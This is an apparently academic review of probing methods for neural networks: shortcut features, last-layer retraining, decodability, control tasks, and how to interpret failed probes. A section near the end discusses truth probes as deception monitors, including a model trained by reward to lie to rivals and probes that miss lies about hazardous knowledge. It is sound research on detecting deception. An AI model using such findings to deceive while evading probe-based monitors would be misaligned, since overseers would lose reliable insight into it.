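Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about data from new sources. They argue that standard training already learns good enough features and that the difficulty is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. They assume no data from the new source is available during training, so refitting the predictor on that data can diagnose the failure but can't solve their problem. Instead, they adjust the activations from each known source to a common form before fitting the predictor.

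Refitting the last layer doesn't always recover so much. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. This raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%. The standard network's last hidden layer may represent shape poorly, or in a form that a linear layer can't easily separate from texture.

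Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that the new layer ignores the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines what the layer uses by mapping which parts of an image activate individual units.

### How much comes from pretraining

All the networks in the table were pretrained on other data before being trained on data with the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect of this pretraining by fitting a last layer to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was already 88.2%, and fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised it only to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger pretraining set that included many of the same kinds of bird, accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

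Waterbirds is weak evidence that a network learns a feature while relying on a shortcut, but better evidence that fine-tuning with a shortcut need not erase a feature the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this in an extreme case by removing every bird with a mismatched background from the training set. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. On the same birds against a plain grey background, it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey-background images.

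Pretraining matters less on other datasets. Training on the task itself improved the refitted accuracy of every network that Izmailov and colleagues tried on hair colour, satellite images and chest X-rays. ResNet-50s that they trained from random weights did poorly after refitting on Waterbirds and satellite images, but came much closer to the pretrained networks on hair colour. The poor result on Waterbirds may be due more to the small number of training images than to the shortcut.

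The same study found that a shortcut feature can become less decodable. In many of the networks trained to recognise hair colour, a probe decoded gender, the shortcut, less accurately after fine-tuning than before. Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent drop. The gender result shows that a feature can lose decodability while still influencing the output.

Weight decay, one suspected cause of lost decodability, had no consistent effect. On the hair colour dataset, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. On satellite images, some weight decay improved the result after refitting. The feature predicts the label in both datasets, so these results don't show how weight decay affects a feature that isn't needed for the task.

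### Two pictures in one

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, using pictures made of two halves. The top half was always a handwritten 0 or 1. Depending on the task, the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, and it always matched the label. The car-or-truck version is the MNIST-CIFAR task, in which Shah and colleagues found that the output did not depend on the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top digit match the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

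When the match was perfect, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong, because they classified pictures by the top digit even when the halves did not match. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the last convolutional layer, using equal numbers of matching and mismatched pictures. Even after training with a perfect match, the probe could identify the bottom digit or the item of clothing with high accuracy, but not the car or truck. When the match was 99% or 95%, the probe did almost as well on all three tasks as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

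They chose a probe because it is a more reliable test than hiding the digit. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which compares two optimisers on the 95% version of MNIST-CIFAR, hides the digit by blacking out the top half of each test image. But a black area looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so a network could still be using the top half to answer.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) confirms Shah and colleagues' finding about the output. Randomising the digit reduced accuracy to about 48%, while randomising the photograph left it at about 99.9%.

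*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, does report networks that respond to the photographs, but they did not come from ordinary training. The first network in each series trained normally and, like the originals, ignored the photograph. The thesis then used singular value decomposition to find the three input directions that each weight matrix amplified most. A new network trained from scratch without access to those directions, and the procedure continued for up to 50 rounds. If the columns of V are the forbidden directions, each gradient step replaces the gradient G of a weight matrix with

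G(I − VVᵀ)

which removes the part of the update that would use them. In the first round, the strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Later networks relied on finer details of the digits and eventually on the photographs. Swapping the cars and trucks had no effect on the early networks but produced error rates above 60% in the late ones.

The thesis also reports how well probes of the middle layers could tell whether the photograph showed a car or a truck. Each probe read the combined activations of five networks. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 points) for networks from late rounds.

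This is weak evidence about what ordinary training leaves in the hidden layers. The early group contained at most one network trained without forbidden directions, and the thesis gives no score for an untrained network, whose score might be close to 65.1%. The swapping tests are more informative because they show that the first network did not use the photographs, but that a small network can use them once the digit's strongest directions are unavailable.

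### Little variance, perfect decodability

Even when a network uses two features equally, one can dominate its activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report both a single input bit and the parity of four others. They measured each feature's share of the variance by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value and calculating how much of the total variation the prediction explained. Their follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the single bit explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the parity about 5%.

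A feature with such a small share can still be perfectly decodable. For example, let e be the easy feature and h the hard one, each equal to 1 or −1 and independent of the other. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a₁ = 5e and a₂ = 5e + h.

| e | h | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ − a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | −4 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | −6 | −1 |

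The two units have variances of 25 and 26. The easy feature accounts for 50 of the total 51, and the hard feature, h, accounts for 1, or about 2%. But a linear probe with weights −1 and 1 recovers h perfectly.

Noise limits the probe. If each unit also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this probe still makes almost no errors. If the standard deviation is 1, its accuracy falls to 76%, while e remains almost perfectly decodable.

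Methods that keep only the largest directions of variation can lose the hard feature. In the example, the largest direction contains 99% of the variance, but the two values of h alternate along it, so no threshold gets more than three of the four cases right. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network. When they kept only its two largest directions, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

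The hard feature mattered to the output despite its small share of the variance. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations with the feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted this difference. For the hard feature, this could reverse every answer about it without changing any answer about the easy feature. It also required a smaller change than for the easy feature, as the hard feature's smaller share of the variance would suggest.

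A feature present in 10% of examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. The gap in variance between easy and hard features was larger in deeper networks, but width made little difference. But a harder feature can sometimes dominate. In ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape took up the most variance even though the networks learned it last.

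Variance does matter when a new classifier could use either of two features. Suppose someone fits a classifier to the two units above, using only examples where e and h both match the label. The only activations in this training set are (5, 6) and (−5, −6), so gradient descent from zero gives weights in the ratio 5 to 6. About 90% of the classifier's score then comes from e, and its prediction matches e whenever the features disagree. A probe fitted on all four combinations of e and h can still decode h perfectly.

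Lampinen and colleagues tested this by fitting new classifiers to their networks' activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The more reliable the two features were, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one over the hard one. Last-layer refitting therefore needs balanced data, because otherwise the new layer would tend to rely on the feature with the larger effect on the activations, as the old one did.

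### Shortcuts in small language models

The same ambiguity can affect probes on language models. Suppose all the code in a training set has comments in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A probe could separate the two classes by language or by whether the text is code. The calculation above suggests that it would rely on whichever feature changes the activations more, even if both are easy to decode.

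Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, studied shortcuts in two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one task, the models learned to tell positive from negative sentences. Singh put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and varied the proportion altered. Raising that proportion from 0% to 99% lowered Llama's accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.2% to 49.0%, about chance, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

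A second shortcut added "Speaker 1:" to positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. It did less damage, and Gemma still scored 84.2% with 99% of the training sentences altered. Yet probes could decode the speaker label almost perfectly from the hidden layers.

Singh proposes that a shortcut is harmful when its direction in the activations lines up with the direction of the task label. To measure this, Singh fits one linear probe for the shortcut and another for the label, then takes the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. At the end of training, the cosine was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma when the shortcut was the capitals, but below 0.01 for both models when it was the speaker labels.

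Other results in the same study fit this explanation less well. A third shortcut was the number of words shared by two sentences, in a task of judging whether the first implied the second. During Llama's training, the cosines for this shortcut and for the speaker labels were both roughly between 0.09 and 0.15, but the gap in accuracy between tests with and without the shortcut was about 15 points for shared words and 30 for speaker labels. The cosines therefore did not show which of the two shortcuts did more harm.

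Singh also trained the models with a penalty on this alignment. The penalty raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and task where it helped. Such uniform gains would be surprising in separate training runs, and the curves meant to show variation between runs are labeled "illustrative". This benefit needs independent replication.

The study does not report how accurately the label probe could read sentiment, which would best show whether a shortcut had displaced the intended feature. Llama's 49.0% is compatible with its hidden layers having either lost or kept sentiment. The BERT results of Kirichenko and colleagues make it plausible that the layers kept it, since refitting the last layer recovered 9 points of worst-group accuracy on one language task and 14 on the other.

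### Why some features survive

Part of the disagreement with the experiments that measured lost decodability comes from the use of different baselines, since the same probe accuracy can be good relative to one baseline and a loss relative to another. Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, and even the features that became less decodable usually remained decodable above chance. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly compared their probes with networks trained on the neglected feature alone.

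The networks in the two groups of experiments also neglected different kinds of feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, the feature the network used already determined the label, so using the other feature could not correct any errors. In the last-layer experiments, the neglected feature was usually more reliable than the shortcut, and the training data contained examples where the shortcut failed.

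The supervised learning signal shows why a few exceptions can matter so much. Suppose a network relies only on a shortcut that is right on a fraction r of the examples, and its confidence matches that rate. The probability q that it gives to the wrong class is 1 − r where the shortcut works and r on the exceptions. For the shortcut's own weight, these two kinds of example push in opposite directions and cancel:

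r(1 − r) − (1 − r)r = 0

A core feature that is always right receives a push in the same direction from both:

r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

This signal is 0.5 at the start of training, when q is 0.5 for every example. It falls to 0.095 with a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and to 0.02 with one that is right 99% of the time. With a perfect shortcut, it approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. The examples that the shortcut gets wrong therefore keep gradient starvation from being complete, unless the network memorises them, as it did in Puli and colleagues' counterexample.

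The calculation fits the results for the car and truck photographs, which became highly decodable when 1% of the digits were misleading but not when none were. It doesn't explain why a 7 and a 9 could still be told apart when there were no misleading examples. A likely reason is that convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, so filters that detect strokes in the top digit also work on the bottom one. Telling cars from trucks probably requires filters that the network doesn't learn from the digits.

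The difficulty of the misleading feature also affects how long the network takes to learn the core feature. *Complexity Matters* found that an easy misleading feature slowed the learning of the core feature even with unlimited training data. A misleading feature about as complex as the core feature could also slow it considerably. A core feature that is missing at one point in training may therefore appear later.

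The neglected feature must also be reliable enough to remain decodable. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a model in which the core feature determines the label apart from some noise, and the shortcut is a noisy copy of the label. In this model, ordinary training guarantees features good enough for a probe only if the core feature has less noise than the shortcut. The two-part pictures meet this condition whenever the digit doesn't perfectly predict the label, because the bottom half always matches it. When labels are noisy and the shortcut predicts them better than the core feature does, the last-layer results are weaker evidence that the core feature remains decodable.

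Layer width is a weaker explanation. The neglected feature remained decodable in ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but lost decodability on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. Pretraining could explain it, since Hermann and Lampinen's networks started from random weights. But pretraining can't explain every case, because the small networks trained on two-part pictures also started from random weights and kept or built the neglected feature in most cases.

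Exceptions and low noise do not always make the harder feature decodable. In Hermann and Lampinen's 32-bit task, the XOR did not become reliably decodable even when it predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the easy feature did so only 80% of the time. By the same calculation, a network relying only on the easy feature would still have had about two thirds of the initial signal for learning the XOR. But there were only 256 examples, so the network could fit the exceptions by memorising them.

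## What the absence of a decodable feature shows

In the 32-bit task, probes could not find the XOR in networks that relied on the easy feature. It is tempting to conclude that those networks did not know the XOR. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. A probe for the feature fails at some layer.
2. If the activations at that layer carried the feature, the probe would have succeeded.
3. If the network knew the feature, the activations at that layer would carry it.

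Therefore, the network does not know the feature.

The conclusion follows as long as "carry" means the same thing both times. If activations carry a feature whenever they determine its value, a probe can easily miss a feature they carry. If they carry only what a linear probe can decode, the probe's success is almost true by definition, but a network might have learned a feature without carrying it in this sense at the probed layer.

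### Information that a limited observer can use

Shannon's mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The information in X about Y that this observer can use is

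I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct value of Y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that aren't given X. If V contains every possible predictor, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

The table applies this to the XOR of two random bits and to the two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that make the XOR linearly decodable.

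| What the observer sees | Usable by linear classifiers | Usable by any predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The raw bits x₂ and x₃ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The hidden units h₁ and h₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The hidden layer makes the existing information about the XOR usable without adding any. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message determines the plain text, but it is useless for prediction until someone decrypts it.

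In language models, the activations almost always determine the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer with smooth activation functions gives different prompts different activations at the last token. This holds with probability one over the random starting weights and remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Among 100,000 real prompts, they found no two with the same activations in any model they tested. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations matched, which took 28 seconds on average.

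When a probe fails to decode a feature of the prompt, the reason is not missing information in Shannon's sense, because a language model's activations determine the prompt and therefore all of its features. This is no evidence that the model knows the feature, since the same holds for untrained models. For example, the activations of a language model with random weights determine whether White can force a win in any chess position that the prompt describes, but that model does not know the answer in any ordinary sense.

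Different activations can also be very close together. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computing the input efficiently, since the activations already determine it. The theorem does not cover image networks with ReLU units, which can give different inputs identical activations, as h₁ and h₂ do for 01 and 10.

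A useful definition of what it means for a layer to "carry" a feature has to specify an observer. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that fitting a linear decoder assumes the network itself can only decode linearly. This is reasonable at the last hidden layer, because the output layer after it is also linear. At earlier layers it is too strict, because the rest of the network can apply nonlinear functions.

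### Features that a probe can miss

A network can store two features along one direction in its activations. Suppose the activation along that direction is −3, −1, 1 or 3, equally often. Its sign gives one feature, and its magnitude gives a second, independent one. A linear probe decodes the sign perfectly. But the activations with large magnitude lie on both sides of those with small magnitude, so a linear probe fitted to the magnitude feature by cross-entropy has a weight of zero and gives every example a probability of one half.

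Squaring the activation gives 1 or 9, which a linear probe can separate. The network's next layer can compute the magnitude with two ReLU units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The magnitude is therefore available to the network one layer later, even though a linear probe cannot decode it at this layer.

The Othello network described earlier is a real example of this problem. Linear probes did poorly when the discs were labelled black or white, but *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes did well with the same labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the nonlinear probes' error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one. Linear probes did well only after *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs relative to the player about to move.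 Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had no good model of the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the released network and found similar results. As a baseline, it also estimated how much of the board a predictor could work out from where players had placed discs, without tracking later flips. The linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline for the relative labels, but even a nonlinear probe achieved only 45% for black and white.

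A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. The linear probes in the relabelling experiment needed around 100,000 training examples to converge, and many studies of language models have far fewer. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used probes to try to distinguish two states of language models in eight settings. Only one result differed reliably from chance, about as many as eight tests would produce by luck. But in English, one of the two states had only 18 to 41 examples, and the paper calls the question underpowered instead of reporting that the distinction is absent.

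Such a test can be weak. With 30 balanced test examples, a probe must get at least 20 right to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and a probe with a true accuracy of 65% would do so only about half the time.

### Stronger probes and control tasks

A more powerful probe misses fewer features, but its success is weaker evidence about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* notes that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. It is then hard to tell how much the network contributed and how much the probe did.

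The random-label test described earlier, called a control task, helps to separate them. For part-of-speech tagging, the researchers assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can tag held-out occurrences correctly only by identifying the word and applying the tag it learned for that word in training.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
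|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored only 0.1 points higher on real tags but was much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer removed some of that ability while barely lowering its score on real tags. Dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

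However, a high score on random labels can come from the activations rather than from what the probe itself learns, because random tags are easier to memorise when the activations clearly identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The control score therefore also depends on the layer. In the earlier study, the first layer of the language model had slightly higher tagging accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, which suggests the same effect.

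The control should therefore match the shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they were decoding more than position.

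### Layers before and after the feature

A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it. In a transformer, this limit applies to all token positions together, but a single position can gain information because attention copies it from others.

A network can use a feature and then discard it, as Kleinman and colleagues' checkerboard network did with the main colour. A probe on its last layer would fail to decode that colour, even though every correct answer depended on it.

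The feature may also appear only after the probed layer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. Up to layer 4, linear probes for the correct verdict had an AUC of at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. By layer 16, their AUC was about 0.95. Probing only the early layers would have missed a verdict that the model computed later.

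A feature can even affect the output from a place where a probe barely detects it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes. This kind of network keeps a vector, or token, for each patch of an image, plus a summary token that it uses to produce the answer. They copied one object's token from an image with two objects into the same place in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the one-object image already had that object in that place.

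The copied token must have contained something about the other object or about the total. Yet linear probes decoded the total only weakly from object tokens in these layers. The probes may have had too little training data, with about 750 images and 768 numbers per token, but the same amount was enough for over 90% accuracy in the final layers. The intervention also copies the whole token, so the answer may have changed because of clues to the count that the probe was not trained to find.

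### What changes with the objective

A network may also lack a feature because nothing in training rewarded it. A researcher can separate this cause from limits of the data or architecture by holding both fixed and changing only the objective. Hermann and Lampinen did this with networks that started from the same initial weights and trained on the same kind of pictures, but learned to name either colour or shape. Shape became more decodable than before training only in the networks trained on shape.

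The network trained on shape learned it, so the pictures must contain shape and the architecture must be able to represent it. The network trained on colour differs only in its target, so the target must explain why shape is less decodable there. The same argument applies to Chen and colleagues' two-digit pictures, where the gap was much larger. The small digit stayed decodable under supervised training but not under SimCLR. A failed probe is therefore a result about one network with one training history, and it can't show that the input lacks the feature or that a network of the same kind could not learn it.

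But the argument does not show that this particular network has learned the feature, since a starved feature may be missing from its weights. The XOR in the 32-bit task is probably an example, because even nonlinear decoders could not recover it reliably from networks that relied on the easy feature. A network that never learned to compute the XOR cannot output it, and fitting a new output layer would not help.

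*Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of this evidence depends on the probes. Ten linear probes that differ only in their learning rates provide little more evidence than one, because they would all miss a feature coded by magnitude. A failure is more convincing if the same method succeeds in a comparable case where the feature is known to be present.

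### Failed truth probes in language models

Researchers fit probes for truth or honesty to language models, partly in the hope of detecting deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can fail on a model trained to deceive because of the choice of probing examples. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

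In the experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

| Secret bit | Listener | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |

With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks the trials in the wrong order for the secret bit. For any such probe, the AUC for the secret bit and the AUC for the prescribed answer on rival trials add up to 1.

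Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The AUC of 0.006 still indicates decodable information, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.994. But the reversed probe could be reading the prescribed answer rather than the secret bit. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial is stronger evidence, though not proof, that the activations encode the secret bit itself, because that bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener, which no linear combination of the two can produce.

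The comparison is limited because the successful probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials that someone monitoring a real model might not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have decoded a copy of it. In another version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity explains the failed truth probes reported by other researchers.

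Fitting a new probe for each condition can also make the conditions look more different than they are. This accounted for much of the apparent difference between 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. New probes fitted on ally trials under each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted under a reference prompt had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUC of 0.986.

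A fixed probe fails when the network moves a feature to a different direction. In Jayabahu's study, probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 on prompts where the model had to infer it, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. Comparing checkpoints during training therefore calls for both fixed and newly fitted probes, with the new ones fitted on examples where the competing features vary independently.

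Other honesty probes fail to transfer. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes lies about hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did not detect these lies, and neither did one that examined the model's denial of having lied. A probe trained on the benchmark itself did detect them, so the activations distinguished the lies from honest answers, although this probe may have used something specific to the benchmark.

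*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that different training examples lead probes to track different things, such as an intention to deceive or whether a statement is correct, so the failure of one probe does not imply that another would fail. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared four types of method for testing a language model's knowledge and found that they often disagreed, and that variants of the same method disagreed too.

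The tests by Villuri and colleagues include a misleading failure and a case where the feature is plausibly absent. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions, half of which had the answer "no", so its accuracy was no better than chance. Yet a linear probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures had an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887, so it mostly ranked the conclusions correctly, but it always fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Shifting the threshold by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

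Villuri and colleagues then asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the score difference had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, these fell to 0.538 and 0.581. They take the result on the longer paths to mean that the information is absent. This is more persuasive than a single failed probe because the same method worked on the logic questions and partly on the shorter paths. The simplest explanation is that the model couldn't keep track of the longer paths, though they used only linear probes and so haven't ruled out a nonlinear code for the ant's position.

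### When a decodable feature is not used

Conversely, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature. In the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, probes decoded the total from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes also decoded the total from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, although replacing that token affected the answer only in the final layers. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a similar delay during training, with features becoming linearly decodable before changes along the decoded direction affect the answer.

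The direction that best decodes a feature can also control the output poorly. Jayabahu added multiples of each probe's direction to the activations of an instructed model and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the secret bit was 1. This rate ranged only from 37% to 52% with the direction that decoded the bit perfectly, but from 16% to 93% with the direction fitted on ally trials, which had failed as a truth probe. These interventions push every answer the same way, so they may only bias the model towards answering 1 and do not show that it uses the truth.

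A successful probe may not be decoding the property it is named for. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic questions, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes predicted a model's failures with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted them better, at 0.86 to 0.93. The probes were mostly detecting which questions are hard for every model rather than the model's knowledge of its own limits.

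### Telling the cases apart

After a failed probe, a researcher needs to find out whether the network never learned the feature, discarded it or coded it nonlinearly. After a successful one, the question is whether the network uses the feature. Six tests help, provided that the probing examples let the feature vary independently of any shortcut:

1. Fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and to versions saved during training, to tell lost decodability from decodability never gained.
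2. Probe every layer, since a feature can be decodable in the middle of a network and not at the end.
3. Fit probes with a hidden layer, and give them a control task. A nonlinear code should raise accuracy on the real feature by much more than on random labels.
4. Randomise the feature in the input and measure the change in the output. If the output changes while everything else stays the same, the network uses the feature, whatever the probes find.
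5. Fine-tune the whole network briefly to report the feature, and compare it with a fresh network given the same training.
6. Train a new network on data without the shortcut.

The following example uses invented numbers. Four networks with the same architecture classify computer-drawn mushrooms as edible or poisonous. In the training pictures, cap colour and gill shape both match the label perfectly. Gill shape has two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researcher tests each probe on 2,000 pictures in which cap colour and gill shape vary independently, so the standard error of its accuracy is about one percentage point. For the control task, each of 200 mushrooms, drawn from many angles, gets a random label.

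| Accuracy for gill shape (invented) | Never learned | Discarded | Coded nonlinearly | Decodable but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last hidden layer | 51% | 52% | 51% | 93% |
| Linear probe, best layer | 54% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Nonlinear probe, last hidden layer | 62% | 63% | 95% | 96% |
| Same nonlinear probe, random labels | 61% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| After brief fine-tuning | 64% | 88% | 92% | 96% |

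An untrained copy scores 51% at the last hidden layer and 54% at its best layer, and a fresh network reaches 63% after the same fine-tuning. None of the four trained networks relies on gill shape, since randomising it leaves accuracy on the original task at 99%, while randomising cap colour lowers accuracy to 50%.

On the network that never learned gill shape, the nonlinear probe scores 62%, but it also scores 61% on random labels, so it is probably recognising individual mushrooms rather than decoding a hidden form of the feature. Fine-tuning gives this network almost no advantage over a fresh one. The researcher then redraws every cap in grey and trains a new network from scratch, and a linear probe decodes gill shape from it with 94% accuracy. The pictures therefore contain the feature, and this architecture can learn it when colour is unavailable. If the linear probe had scored 51% on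 the new network too, competition from colour would not have been the explanation.

If the untrained copy had scored 70% at the last hidden layer, a score of 51% after training would mean that training had removed decodability the random weights provided. The best-layer score in the "discarded" column shows a loss across layers, which can happen even if gill shape was never decodable at the last layer during training.

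In the fine-tuning test, a trained network may learn faster than a fresh one just because it already has good detectors for edges and curves. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on the same task with pictures in which every mushroom had the same gills. If the original network still learned faster, that would be better evidence that it had learned something about gill shape. For large language models, training a new network without the shortcut is usually too expensive. A failed probe may then be good evidence about the existing model, but it would not show whether different training would have produced the feature.
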